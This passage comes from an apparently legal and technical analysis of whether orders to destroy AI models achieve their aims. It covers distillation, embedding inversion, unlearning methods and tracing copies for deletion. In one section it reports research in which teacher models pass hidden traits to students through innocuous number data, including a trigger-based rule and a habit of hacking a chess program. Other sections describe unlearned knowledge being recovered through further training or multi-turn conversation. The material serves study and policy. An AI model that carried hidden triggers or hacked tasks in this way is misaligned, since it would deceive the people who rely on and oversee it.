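A translated embedding counted as correct if it was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any of about 8,000 others. Translations between ordinary text models were correct 82 to 100 percent of the time on material like the training data. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1 to 100 percent, depending on the pair of models.

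They then tried to read 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, using only translated embeddings. With the best pairs of models, the output revealed some information about 80 percent of the emails, as judged by a language model. That standard is low. For example, from a message to someone called John about trades on a particular date, the program produced a phrase about future transactions awaiting "John G". An investigator or a blackmailer might find that useful, but it contains much less than the email itself.

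Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. For one pair of models, it was 81 percent with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model and 1 percent with 10,000. Destroying the embedding model may therefore protect a small leaked database well but a large one poorly. Deleting the embeddings too would be safer.

### How a student copies its teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google, set out the standard method for distilling a teacher model into a student. The main idea is that the student should also copy the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers.

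Suppose the teacher has to say which of three people is in a photo: Ana, her sister Bea, or Carl. The photo shows Ana. The teacher gives the three names scores of 8, 4 and 0, then converts the scores s into probabilities p with this formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

T is called the temperature. At the normal setting of 1, the teacher gives Ana a probability of 0.982, and the difference between Bea and Carl almost disappears. Raising T to 4 flattens the probabilities and makes that difference visible. Now suppose the student, partway through training, gives scores of 4, 0 and 0.

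| | Ana | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, T = 4 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which combines two kinds of error:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(y, q^{(1)}) + \lambda\,T^2\,H(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)})$$

Here y is the correct label, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the temperature shown. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ. For a given p, it is smallest when q equals p. The engineer chooses λ, the weight on copying the teacher. A high temperature shrinks the second term's effect on training by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

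The student already gives Ana a probability of 0.965 at normal temperature, so its error on the correct label is only 0.036. That label treats Bea and Carl as equally wrong. The student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities. Its cross-entropy with them is 0.886, against a minimum of 0.832, and to close the gap it must raise its probability for Bea and lower its probability for Carl. It then learns that Ana looks more like Bea than like Carl, which the teacher learned from photos the student never processed. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains the benefit in the same way, saying that high probabilities for two classes suggest an image lies near the boundary between them, which the label alone doesn't show.

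One language model (the student) can learn from another (the teacher) one token at a time. At each step, the teacher assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens, and someone with full access to the teacher can train the student to match them. A customer who sees only the teacher's finished text can still train a student on it, but each word provides less information.

In a third arrangement, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use this method. It complicates a destruction order because the company can have a student model without any text the teacher wrote, so a search of its disks for the deleted model's text would find nothing.

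A good distilled model defeats the aim of forfeiture more completely than anything else that survives deletion, because the company keeps a working product. It may defeat the other purposes too, since a model trained to copy the original's answers will also copy many of its errors and could repeat private details from those answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company might remove everything connected with the unlawful data from the old model's output before training on it. Subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, makes this filtering less reliable than it sounds.

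*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filters out any answer containing anything but numbers. The experimenter then trains a student model on the remaining answers and asks it for its favorite animal. The student often says cats, although no animal appeared in its training data.

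In Cloud's experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same starting model and failed when, for example, a GPT-4.1 teacher produced numbers for a Qwen student. Cloud's team attributed this to the shared starting point. The teacher's fondness for cats is a small change to its weights that slightly alters everything it produces, including numbers. A student that began with the same weights can best match those numbers by changing its own weights in a similar direction, so it becomes fond of cats too.

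The effect can be large, but it was fragile when Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves and a Qwen model. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent in the best run with the model's standard opening instruction, but it was only 12.9 percent when they removed that instruction before asking the question. The effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to them.

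Their title calls the effect an artifact of LoRA, but later work suggests that is too strong. Feng and colleagues agree that the effect is usually absent when all the weights are trained, but Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model trained that way. Even if the effect did depend on LoRA, it would still be a concern because many companies fine-tune with LoRA.

Other replications had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal result in a Qwen model, with some differences in the size of the effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models using the standard setup. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the effect appeared in eight new tasks, but unevenly. When the task was summarizing text, a preference for whales passed on almost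 every time and a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method for detecting and blocking hidden traits.

A shared starting model helps but is not essential. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models and counted the students that named the animal more readily than any student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and received their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, with a typical gain of less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to model-specific parts of the signal that carry over poorly to other models.

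Nobody would order a model destroyed for liking wolves. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits closer to the ones regulators care about, again with teachers and students from the same starting model:

- **A skill.** They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, against the teacher's 95.2.
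- **A hidden rule.** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its number lists did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for men's names.
- **Cheating.** The teacher hacked a chess program to win. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model.

The student learned a harder skill, predicting the output of a small random network, only when it could copy the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text taught it only the right format for an answer. In every case the student remained worse than the teacher.

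Hidden traits pass most easily between models built from the same base model. This is a concern for destruction orders because a company that destroys a fine-tuned model will often build its replacement from the same base. If it trains the replacement on the old model's output, a keyword search can't show that the output is clean, so the regulator would do better to ask which model generated the data.

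None of these experiments used a model trained on unlawful personal data, and none showed that lists of numbers can pass on private facts. The results are a good reason to be suspicious of data from a destroyed model that had a hidden rule or a habit of cheating, but they give little support for destroying every spreadsheet the model filled in.

### When the student belongs to someone else

So far, the company under the order has owned everything that survived. But if the public can query a model, other people may also have used its outputs to train student models without the developer's knowledge.

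OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled its models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are accusations against competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any student model learned from them. But they show that a developer may discover the copying only after it has happened, if at all.

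Embedding models can be copied in the same way. Raelijohn and colleagues cite 2025 work in which researchers sent text to commercial embedding models, collected the embeddings, and trained small models to reproduce them. The copies kept most of the originals' ability to find relevant documents. Such a copy could undo part of the privacy benefit of destroying an embedding model, because someone who also had an old database could compute roughly compatible embeddings, search the database, and perhaps recover text from it.

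When an outsider trains a student model on the answers of another company's model, the student often starts from a different base model, so it is less likely to pick up the teacher's hidden traits. It still learns ordinary skills, because the outsider collects answers that demonstrate them. If a court then has the teacher destroyed, the outsider may own the best surviving version of it and will have one fewer competitor. The order still takes the model away from the company that broke the law, but the model's abilities remain in use.

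### Rebuilding from code and experience

A company that trains a model also learns things that aren't stored in the weights, such as which network design works, how fast to adjust the weights, which photos to discard and which promising ideas fail. It writes some of this into code and settings, and its engineers remember the rest.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company needs 40 trial runs at $50,000 each to find good settings, then a final run at $200,000. The first model costs $2.2 million in computing. If a court orders the model destroyed, the company can buy lawful photos, reuse the settings and train a replacement for $200,000 plus the price of the photos. Computing for the replacement costs less than a tenth of the original bill.

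Research on embeddings shows how much work a published method can save. Elaasar and Lopes adapted the published Vec2Text code and training method to attack a newer OpenAI model. This took a handful of code changes and about 62 hours of training on five graphics processors.

Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that a company keeps its lead over competitors if its training pipeline survives. They cite a 1990 trade-secret case, *Integrated Cash Management Services v. Digital Transactions*, in which a federal appeals court accepted an injunction to cancel a head start gained from someone else's secrets. A temporary ban on selling a replacement model would work the same way. This seems more sensible than trying to delete what the engineers know, and it leaves them free to work.

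The know-how a company keeps after destroying a model defeats only an order's aims of forfeiture and deterrence. An engineer who remembers a good learning rate can't use it to identify anyone's face. If the order is meant to protect privacy or prevent harmful use, it hardly matters that the company could build another model, as long as the company uses lawful data and fixes the fault.

### What the FTC's wording covers

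The FTC's Everalbum order defines Affected Work Product as models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the Ever app's users. No court has interpreted the quoted phrase. The table gives the writer's reading, based on the phrase's ordinary meaning and the rest of the order.

| What survives | Does the clause cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions | Plainly | They are models, and the company used users' photos to make them |
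| A student trained by running users' photos through the teacher | Plainly | The company used the photos directly |
| A student trained on other photos | Arguable | Users' photos shaped the teacher but were not in the student's training set |
| A new model trained on the old one's labels, selections or text | Arguable | The photos' influence is again indirect |
| Settings tuned on users' photos, such as a match threshold | Arguable | They may count as part of an algorithm |
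| Embeddings | No | They are data, which is why the order has a separate clause for them |
| Labels, filtered collections and synthetic text | No | They are data too |
| General training code and staff experience | No | Code written without the photos falls outside the definition, and memory is not a model |
| A stranger's student | Not in practice | The order doesn't bind an unconnected company |

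The arguable cases depend mostly on the meaning of "using". A company would say that it developed the student using licensed photos and a teacher's answers, not the Ever photos. The order gives this argument some support because it defines a face embedding as data "derived in whole or in part from" an image. The FTC's lawyers therefore had wording that covers indirect descent, but chose "using" for models.

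The FTC would reply that "in part" is meant to cover indirect use, and that the student learned to tell faces apart from the Ever photos, through the teacher. This is the better reading when the student does the same job as the teacher and learned it mainly from the teacher's answers. Otherwise a company could distill its model in the 90 days before the deadline and then truthfully swear that it had deleted the original. The FTC's case is weaker if the old model only helped discard blurry pictures from a large licensed collection.

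Everalbum's training sets of cropped faces were neither models nor embeddings, and the order's clause on photos covered only users who had tried to leave the service. Read this way, the order let the company keep everyone else's cropped faces, although its consent rule restricted training on them again.

Other FTC orders use broader wording. Rite Aid had to delete data, models and algorithms "derived" from its images, which would cover labels and embeddings and makes a distilled student model much harder to exclude. The Cambridge Analytica order covered any work product that originated even partly from the Facebook data. Neither order solves the problem of a student model held by an unrelated third party, because that depends on whom an order binds.

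Broad wording such as "derived in part" sets no limit on how far an order reaches. Suppose the old model labeled 1 percent of the photos used to train a second model, and the second labeled 1 percent of those used to train a third. Read literally, the order would require destroying the third model too, even though the old model's influence on it is probably too small to measure. A court or regulator could avoid this by listing what must be destroyed, such as embeddings, labels and any student model trained mainly on the old model's answers, and by stating how many generations of later models the order covers.

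## Retraining or unlearning in place of destruction

A court or regulator may let a company keep offering its service if the model behind it is free of the unlawful data. The company could train a new model without that data, or try to remove the data's influence from the old one. Achille and colleagues sort the methods by when the company has to act and how much of the data's influence can remain.

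| When the company acts | No influence remains | Very little influence remains |
|---|---|---|
| After finding the problem | Retraining | Machine unlearning |
| During training, to make later removal cheaper | Separate sub-models for separate parts of the data | None listed |
| During training, to make later removal unnecessary | Training on an imitation of the data | Differential privacy |

Imitation and differential privacy would help least against an order like Everalbum's. To imitate a dataset of pictures, a developer trains an image generator on the originals, has it produce new pictures that differ from them as much as possible, and trains the final model only on the new ones. When Achille and colleagues tried this with a model that identifies flowers, its accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 96 percent for a model trained on the originals. It is also doubtful that no influence remains.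 The generator learned from the originals, so its output is a derived dataset, which an order worded like Rite Aid's would cover.

Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that removing any one person's record would barely change the probability of getting a particular model. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. Under a rule cited in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), if one record can change the probability of any result by about 10 percent, 50 records together could change it by a factor of about 148. The guarantee would be useless for the millions of faces in Everalbum's datasets.

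### Retraining from the start

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, begin with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers were no longer to use their data. The team asked what this should mean for a model that had already learned from those records, and proposed a definition:

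$$R(D, A(D), i) \overset{d}{=} A(D_{-i})$$

Here D is the training data, A is the training procedure, and D₋ᵢ is the data without record i. R is the deletion procedure, which starts from the trained model A(D). Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. The definition therefore requires R to produce each possible model exactly as often as training without record i would.

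Retraining meets this definition automatically, because the company deletes the record and runs A again. Researchers therefore judge other methods against it and often call it the "gold standard".

Retraining's main drawback is cost. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Retraining can also disrupt customers' software, because, as Achille and colleagues note, even a model retrained on the same data can behave too differently from the old one. A security firm that switched to a new face-recognition network, for example, would have to recompute every stored embedding, and it may no longer have the photos.

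The company also has to find all the data it is supposed to leave out, because retraining excludes only the items that someone has identified. Bogen and colleagues ask what should happen to family pictures when one relative wants to be removed, or to pictures in which that person is only in the background.

A subtler problem is that the definition treats the training procedure as fixed. In practice, A includes the filter that chose the photos, the model that labeled them and the settings that engineers picked after trial runs. If the company used the unlawful photos, F, to develop any of these, the procedure itself depends on them. Writing that dependence as a subscript gives two different results:

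$$A_{D}(D \setminus F) \quad \text{and} \quad A_{D \setminus F}(D \setminus F)$$

On the left, the company leaves the photos out of the final training run but reuses the tools it developed with them. On the right, it also rebuilds the tools, and only this approach produces the model a law-abiding company would have had.

*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) proves that the approximate unlearning methods proposed up to then all fail if the developer chose the model's settings using records it later has to delete. This matters less for privacy than for an order meant to take away what the company gained. If such an order allows retraining, it should specify which filters, labels and teacher models the company has to replace.

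### Planning for deletion with shards

A company that expects deletion requests can arrange its training so that each record influences only part of the model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version in *Machine Unlearning*:

1. Divide the training data into parts called shards, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate sub-model on each shard, without passing anything between them.
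3. When a customer sends a photo, have every sub-model give an answer and return the most common one.
4. When someone withdraws, delete that person's record and retrain only the sub-model for its shard.

The company can also feed each shard to its sub-model in slices, saving a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete a record, it retrains from the last checkpoint saved before that record was used. For one randomly placed record, this saves up to a third of the retraining work on average, but the company has to store the checkpoints.

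If the company carries out the steps honestly, the result is as clean as retraining the whole system, because no other sub-model ever used the record. The savings, however, depend on how many records have to go. Suppose the company has a million photos in 20 equal shards. Removing one photo means retraining one shard, or 5 percent of the full job. If it has to remove 50 photos scattered at random, each shard has a 0.95⁵⁰ chance, or about 8 percent, of containing none of them. The average number of shards affected is

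$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^{50}) \approx 18.5$$

so the company has to redo about 92 percent of the training to remove 0.005 percent of the photos.

| Photos removed together | Shards affected, on average | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Handling the requests one at a time would be worse, because fifty separate retrainings of one shard each take two and a half times as much computation as retraining the full model.

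Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears above about three deletion requests per shard, or 60 photos here. They thought this acceptable because individual requests are rare, perhaps one record in a million. Everalbum's order covered models built with any of its app users' photos, so random sharding would not have reduced the retraining it had to do.

Sharding can also make a model less accurate, because each sub-model learns from only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on two simple tasks, and deletion was 2.5 to 4.6 times as fast as full retraining. On ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast, and the right category was among the system's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often. Starting every sub-model from a network already trained on public pictures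 reduced this kind of loss to less than one percentage point in a test with ten shards, but this helps only if the public pictures are lawful.

Sharding by source suits a mass order much better. If the company had kept its app users' photos in four shards and its licensed photos in the other sixteen, it could switch off four sub-models the same day without retraining anything. Achille and colleagues warn that a sub-model trained on a single source may learn that source's peculiarities, which can make the combined system much less accurate. For data whose legal status is uncertain, such as photos bought from a supplier with vague paperwork, that loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. But a company has to choose this design before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 to it.

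*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a further gap in the guarantee, which assumes that people decide whether to withdraw without regard to what the published model reveals. If security researchers identify the people whose data a model leaks, and those people all withdraw, their requests depend on random choices made in training. The remaining sub-models can then differ detectably from those that clean training would have produced. This mainly affects individual requests, because a regulator usually selects records by how the company obtained them, regardless of the model's behavior.

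### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning alters the existing weights instead of training new ones. Its formal aim is a weaker form of Ginart's definition. Let U be the model after unlearning and V a model that never had the forbidden data. For every set E of possible models, the method must ensure that

$$P(U \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(V \in E) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with U and V exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models are statistically identical. Larger values allow a larger difference.

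Koloskova and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If a clean model would recognize a particular face with a probability of 1 percent, that probability could be at most about 2.7 percent after unlearning. The same limit applies to any other test of the model, so nobody could tell with much confidence whether a given model was the clean one. In their version, V also goes through the noisy treatment described below, so the unlearned model is compared with a clean model that has been damaged in the same way.

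Their main algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat the weights as one long list of numbers, and scale the list down if its overall size exceeds a fixed limit.
2. Take a batch of the data the company may keep, and calculate the usual training adjustment, g. Scale that down too if it exceeds a second limit.
3. Apply the adjustment, pull all the weights slightly toward zero, and add random noise to each one.
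4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is sufficient for the chosen ε and δ.
5. Train normally on the permitted data to repair the damage.

As a formula, the third step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,(\text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda w_t) + \text{noise}$$

where γ sets the size of the step and λ the strength of the pull toward zero. The limit in the first step matters because it caps how far apart the tainted weights and clean ones can be at the start. The noise then blurs the difference that remains. The forbidden data plays no part in any step, so the repair can't bring it back.

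The experiments used tiny networks, with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and removed a random tenth of the data. In one run the noise cut accuracy almost to zero, but the repair quickly restored it. The algorithm needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50 percent accuracy on a standard set of small pictures, while retraining needed 30. In a harder test, which unlearned only the last layers of a larger network, it reached 60 percent in 32 passes against 34 for retraining, a saving that would hardly persuade a company to accept a weaker guarantee.

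The problem is worse in large networks because every weight needs noise. The overall size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so going from 20,000 weights to 20 billion makes it a thousand times larger. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their method can scale.

Another approach is to calculate where the weights would have ended up without the record. In simple models such as logistic regression, the training error forms a single bowl with one lowest point, and removing a record moves that point slightly. Suriyakumar and Wilson estimate the movement from the shape of the bowl:

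$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here n is the number of records, and moving the weights in the direction ∇ℓ(z) makes the model fit the deleted record z less well. H is a table of how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. When the company deletes a small share of its records, the estimate is very close, so a little noise hides the remaining error.

A neural network's error has many low points, and the deleted records may have affected which one training reached. The formula can't undo that. H also needs a row and a column for every weight, so a billion weights would require a billion billion entries. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, calls the many low points a key barrier to certified unlearning. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) notes that recent methods typically rely on assumptions that limit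 their use on modern networks. Its method tries to reduce the usual loss of accuracy by adding noise to one block of weights at a time.

### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

Most methods that developers call unlearning in large language models offer no such guarantee. They train the model further so that it stops producing certain material. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's outputs is a different goal from removing the influence of data on its weights, and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

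Removing material from the training data may not stop a model from producing an output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, yet it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photos of Disney characters. A filter can suppress pictures of Spider-Man, but it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and the filter itself probably had to learn what Spider-Man looks like.

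Whether a company needs removal or suppression depends on the legal duty. If people never agreed to the use of their photos in training, removal answers the complaint in a way a filter doesn't, even if the model can still guess things about them from other people's data. If a chatbot keeps giving out someone's address, suppression is more urgent. The European Union's highest court accepted suppression in a 2019 search engine case, requiring Google to hide certain results from users in the EU but not to erase the underlying data.

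Copyright is harder, because infringement depends on whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work and whether the use is fair. No program can calculate either. Removing every picture of a character might prevent lawful parodies and still allow unlawful copies. A filter also wouldn't satisfy the Munich court's injunction against Suno, because the injunction covers the weights themselves.

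Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should expect reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results. That standard is sensible for harmful outputs, which no developer can prevent completely, but poor when a company must give up what it gained from unlawful data, because the company keeps the whole gain after suppression.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Researchers often test suppression with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful to attackers. One common method, RMU, trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal signals while harmless text leaves them nearly unchanged. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer method lowered a model's average score on the biology and computer security questions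 to 35.1 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The model kept at least 95 percent of its score on a general knowledge test.

A low score shows that a model doesn't answer the questions correctly, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a 2024 evaluation in which very little further training restored most of what RMU had apparently removed. It concludes that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

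Knowledge can also return without any change to the weights. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that models that withheld supposedly forgotten information when asked once often gave it during a longer conversation. Stronger unlearning seemed to help, but often because the model's answers had become rigid, not because the knowledge was gone.

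*DUET* (2026) measured the difference with 500 questions about Harry Potter. An unaltered model scored 40.0 on a measure of recall. Adding an instruction to withhold the material lowered the score to 4.5, but it rose to 37.6 when the testers challenged the instruction. A model trained to imitate the instructed one scored 6.0 before the challenge and 7.3 after. Training therefore held up much better than the instruction, but a challenge in conversation is easier to resist than further training.

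Unlearning can also remove too much. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* points out that the usual tests check whether a model has kept knowledge of subjects far from the one removed. A model that has forgotten how to make a poison may also have lost related facts that a doctor needs, and its score on these tests would hardly change.

The choice of test can determine which unlearning method ranks highest. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method suppressed its target strongly but did badly on privacy, because it behaved unlike a model never trained on the data. When the researchers left privacy out of the combined score, that method overtook a rival that had beaten it. A company that chooses its own tests could therefore pick ones that favor its method, so an order that accepts unlearning should set the tests and passing scores beforehand.

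Xu and colleagues add that testing a model alone can't show that information is gone from a whole service. A chatbot may also draw on a document database, stored summaries and a memory of past conversations, any of which could put the information back into its answers. Later updates to the model can also restore it.

### Distilling after unlearning

The most promising results come from training a new model on the answers of one that has already gone through unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether making a model behave as if it had never learned something is enough to remove what it learned. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the English-only model's on text in both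 languages.

On any test of its answers, the bilingual model now appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when the team trained both models on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only on the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still retains most of the knowledge it appeared to have lost.

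The team then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, since a real developer would not have a perfect teacher. Students that started from random weights still relearned far more slowly than the unlearned models themselves, and in some cases came close to a model trained on filtered data.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing, so the team also tried a less demanding version called UNDO. It adds noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by training the noised model to match the outputs of the undamaged one. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of full retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, while filtering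 needs labels for all of it.

The results were weaker on a realistic model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could use far more, but nobody has yet shown that more repair training solves the problem in a frontier model.

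Distillation after unlearning suits an order to remove a dangerous ability much better than an order about unlawful data. Lee and colleagues define success by what a model can no longer do, and the examples they use for unlearning need not come from its training data. A company could use the method to remove a model's knowledge of weapons, but not to remove the influence of stolen photos from a face recognizer, because the new model would still learn to recognize faces from the one trained on those photos.

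### Which orders each method could satisfy

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Kind of order it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with clean data and clean tools | The full cost of training again | The data had no influence; similar outputs are still possible | A data-based order that allows a replacement |
| Random shards | Small for a few records, nearly full for many; some loss of accuracy | Same as retraining, for the deleted records | Individual erasure requests |
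| Shards by source | Almost nothing at deletion; possibly a large loss of accuracy | Same as retraining, for the whole source | A data-based order against one source |
| Certified unlearning | Somewhat less than retraining in small networks; unproven in large ones | Statistically close to a clean model, within a stated limit | Individual requests, if the regulator accepts a statistical standard |
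| Unlearning without a certificate | Low | None beyond the tests passed | A use-based order, as a temporary measure |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | 60 to 80 percent of retraining in the best small experiments | None, but relearning is much slower | A use-based order against a dangerous ability |
| Output filters | Low, but continuing | None about the weights | A use-based order, while the company alone runs the model |

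## Tracing every copy and proving deletion

Even a company that may replace its model with a clean one has to erase the old weights eventually, and it can't erase a copy it has forgotten. The FTC's orders set deadlines for deletion but leave the company to work out how to find everything. A careful company would take eight steps:

1. Freeze changes. The company stops training new models from the affected ones, stops copying them, and suspends any automatic deletion of files and logs that could help trace them.
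2. List the tainted sources, meaning every dataset that contains the unlawful photos, under whatever name an engineer saved it.
3. Follow the lineage record forward. The company adds every model and dataset that it made from something on the list, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new.
4. Classify each descendant as one to delete, one to keep for a legal reason, or one outside the order, and write down why.
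5. Notify outside holders, such as customers and contractors, and ask whether they passed copies on.
6. Delete every copy that the order covers.
7. Check the result with a search that doesn't rely on the lineage record, run by people who didn't do the deleting.
8. Report what the company found, when and how it erased each item, and what it kept and why.

The order of the steps matters because an engineer who starts erasing on the first day may wipe the training logs that would have led to a forgotten fine-tuned model, and a customer who hears about the deletion only afterwards has no time to find a replacement. The third step also needs a good record of lineage. Without one, a company has to piece the lineage together from training scripts, file dates and computing bills.

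### One model and its forty copies

Suppose the face-recognition company must delete everything derived from its app users' photos. Its lineage record shows that it saved fourteen checkpoints while training the base model, and that it used only licensed photos until after the fourth. The first four checkpoints are therefore clean, and the company can keep them. From the app photos onward, the record leads to 40 copies that have to go. (Each backup contains several of the other files but counts as one copy.)

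| What the company finds | Copies | Who can erase them |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights of the base model | 3 | The company |
| Checkpoints 5 to 14 | 10 | The company |
| Two fine-tuned versions, for an airport and a shopping mall | 4 | The company |
| Distilled model for door locks | 2 | The company |
| Index of embeddings computed from app users' photos | 2 | The company |
| Files on engineers' laptops and test machines | 3 | The company, if the engineers cooperate |
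| Monthly backups in cloud storage | 12 | The cloud provider, on the company's instructions |
| Customer installations: two airport servers and two door controllers | 4 | The customers |

The company's direct control ends at the cloud provider. The provider should follow its instructions, but the company can't inspect the provider's disks. For copies at customers' premises, the company has only its contracts. If the airport's contract has a deletion clause, the company can sue to enforce it. If the installed software checks for a valid license each day, the company can stop it from running, though the file stays on the server. If an airport technician copied the model to a home computer, the company has no contract with that person and probably doesn't know about the copy. If the company had published its weights, the table would need another row for downloaded copies, and nobody would know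 how many there were.

### The odds of finding everything

Suppose the company finds each of the 40 copies with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of them is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 percent. On average it misses two. To have a 95 percent chance of a complete search, it would need to find each copy with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

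In practice, one mistake usually hides several copies, so misses are not independent. If nobody remembers the cloud account that holds the twelve backups, the company misses them all. Suppose that the copies in each row of the table are found or missed together, again with a 95 percent chance of finding them. With eight rows, the chance of finding everything rises to 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. The company still misses two copies on average, but it usually misses none, and when it fails it leaves about six behind.

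The same reasoning applies to the check in step seven. A second search that independently caught 95 percent of what the first one missed would raise the 13 percent to about 90 percent, but one that starts from the same lineage record will overlook the same cloud account and add almost nothing. The checkers should therefore look for the files themselves. They can search the company's storage for a file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, which finds exact copies under any name. But saving the weights in a more compact format changes the fingerprint, so they should also look for unexplained large files and check the bills for storage missing from the lineage record.

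### Deleting a file from real storage

Deleting a file from an ordinary disk usually removes only the record of where the file is. The contents stay until new data overwrites them, and recovery software can often read them before then. Solid-state drives are harder to clean by overwriting, because they write new data to different cells and may leave the old version in place. Their makers provide erase commands, and a company that doesn't trust those commands can shred the drive.

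Cloud storage adds copies that the customer never asked for. Providers keep replicas in several places so a fire in one building doesn't destroy the data, and many keep deleted files for a few weeks so customers can undo a mistake. OpenAI tells users in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The newspapers and other publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) quote it as telling the court that it keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back".

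That is sensible engineering, but it conflicts with a short legal deadline. Cambridge Analytica had ten days to delete its algorithms. A company with the same deadline and a 30-day undo period could delete a model on the tenth day, swear that it had done so, and restore the model on the fortieth. An order should count a model as deleted only when nobody can restore it.

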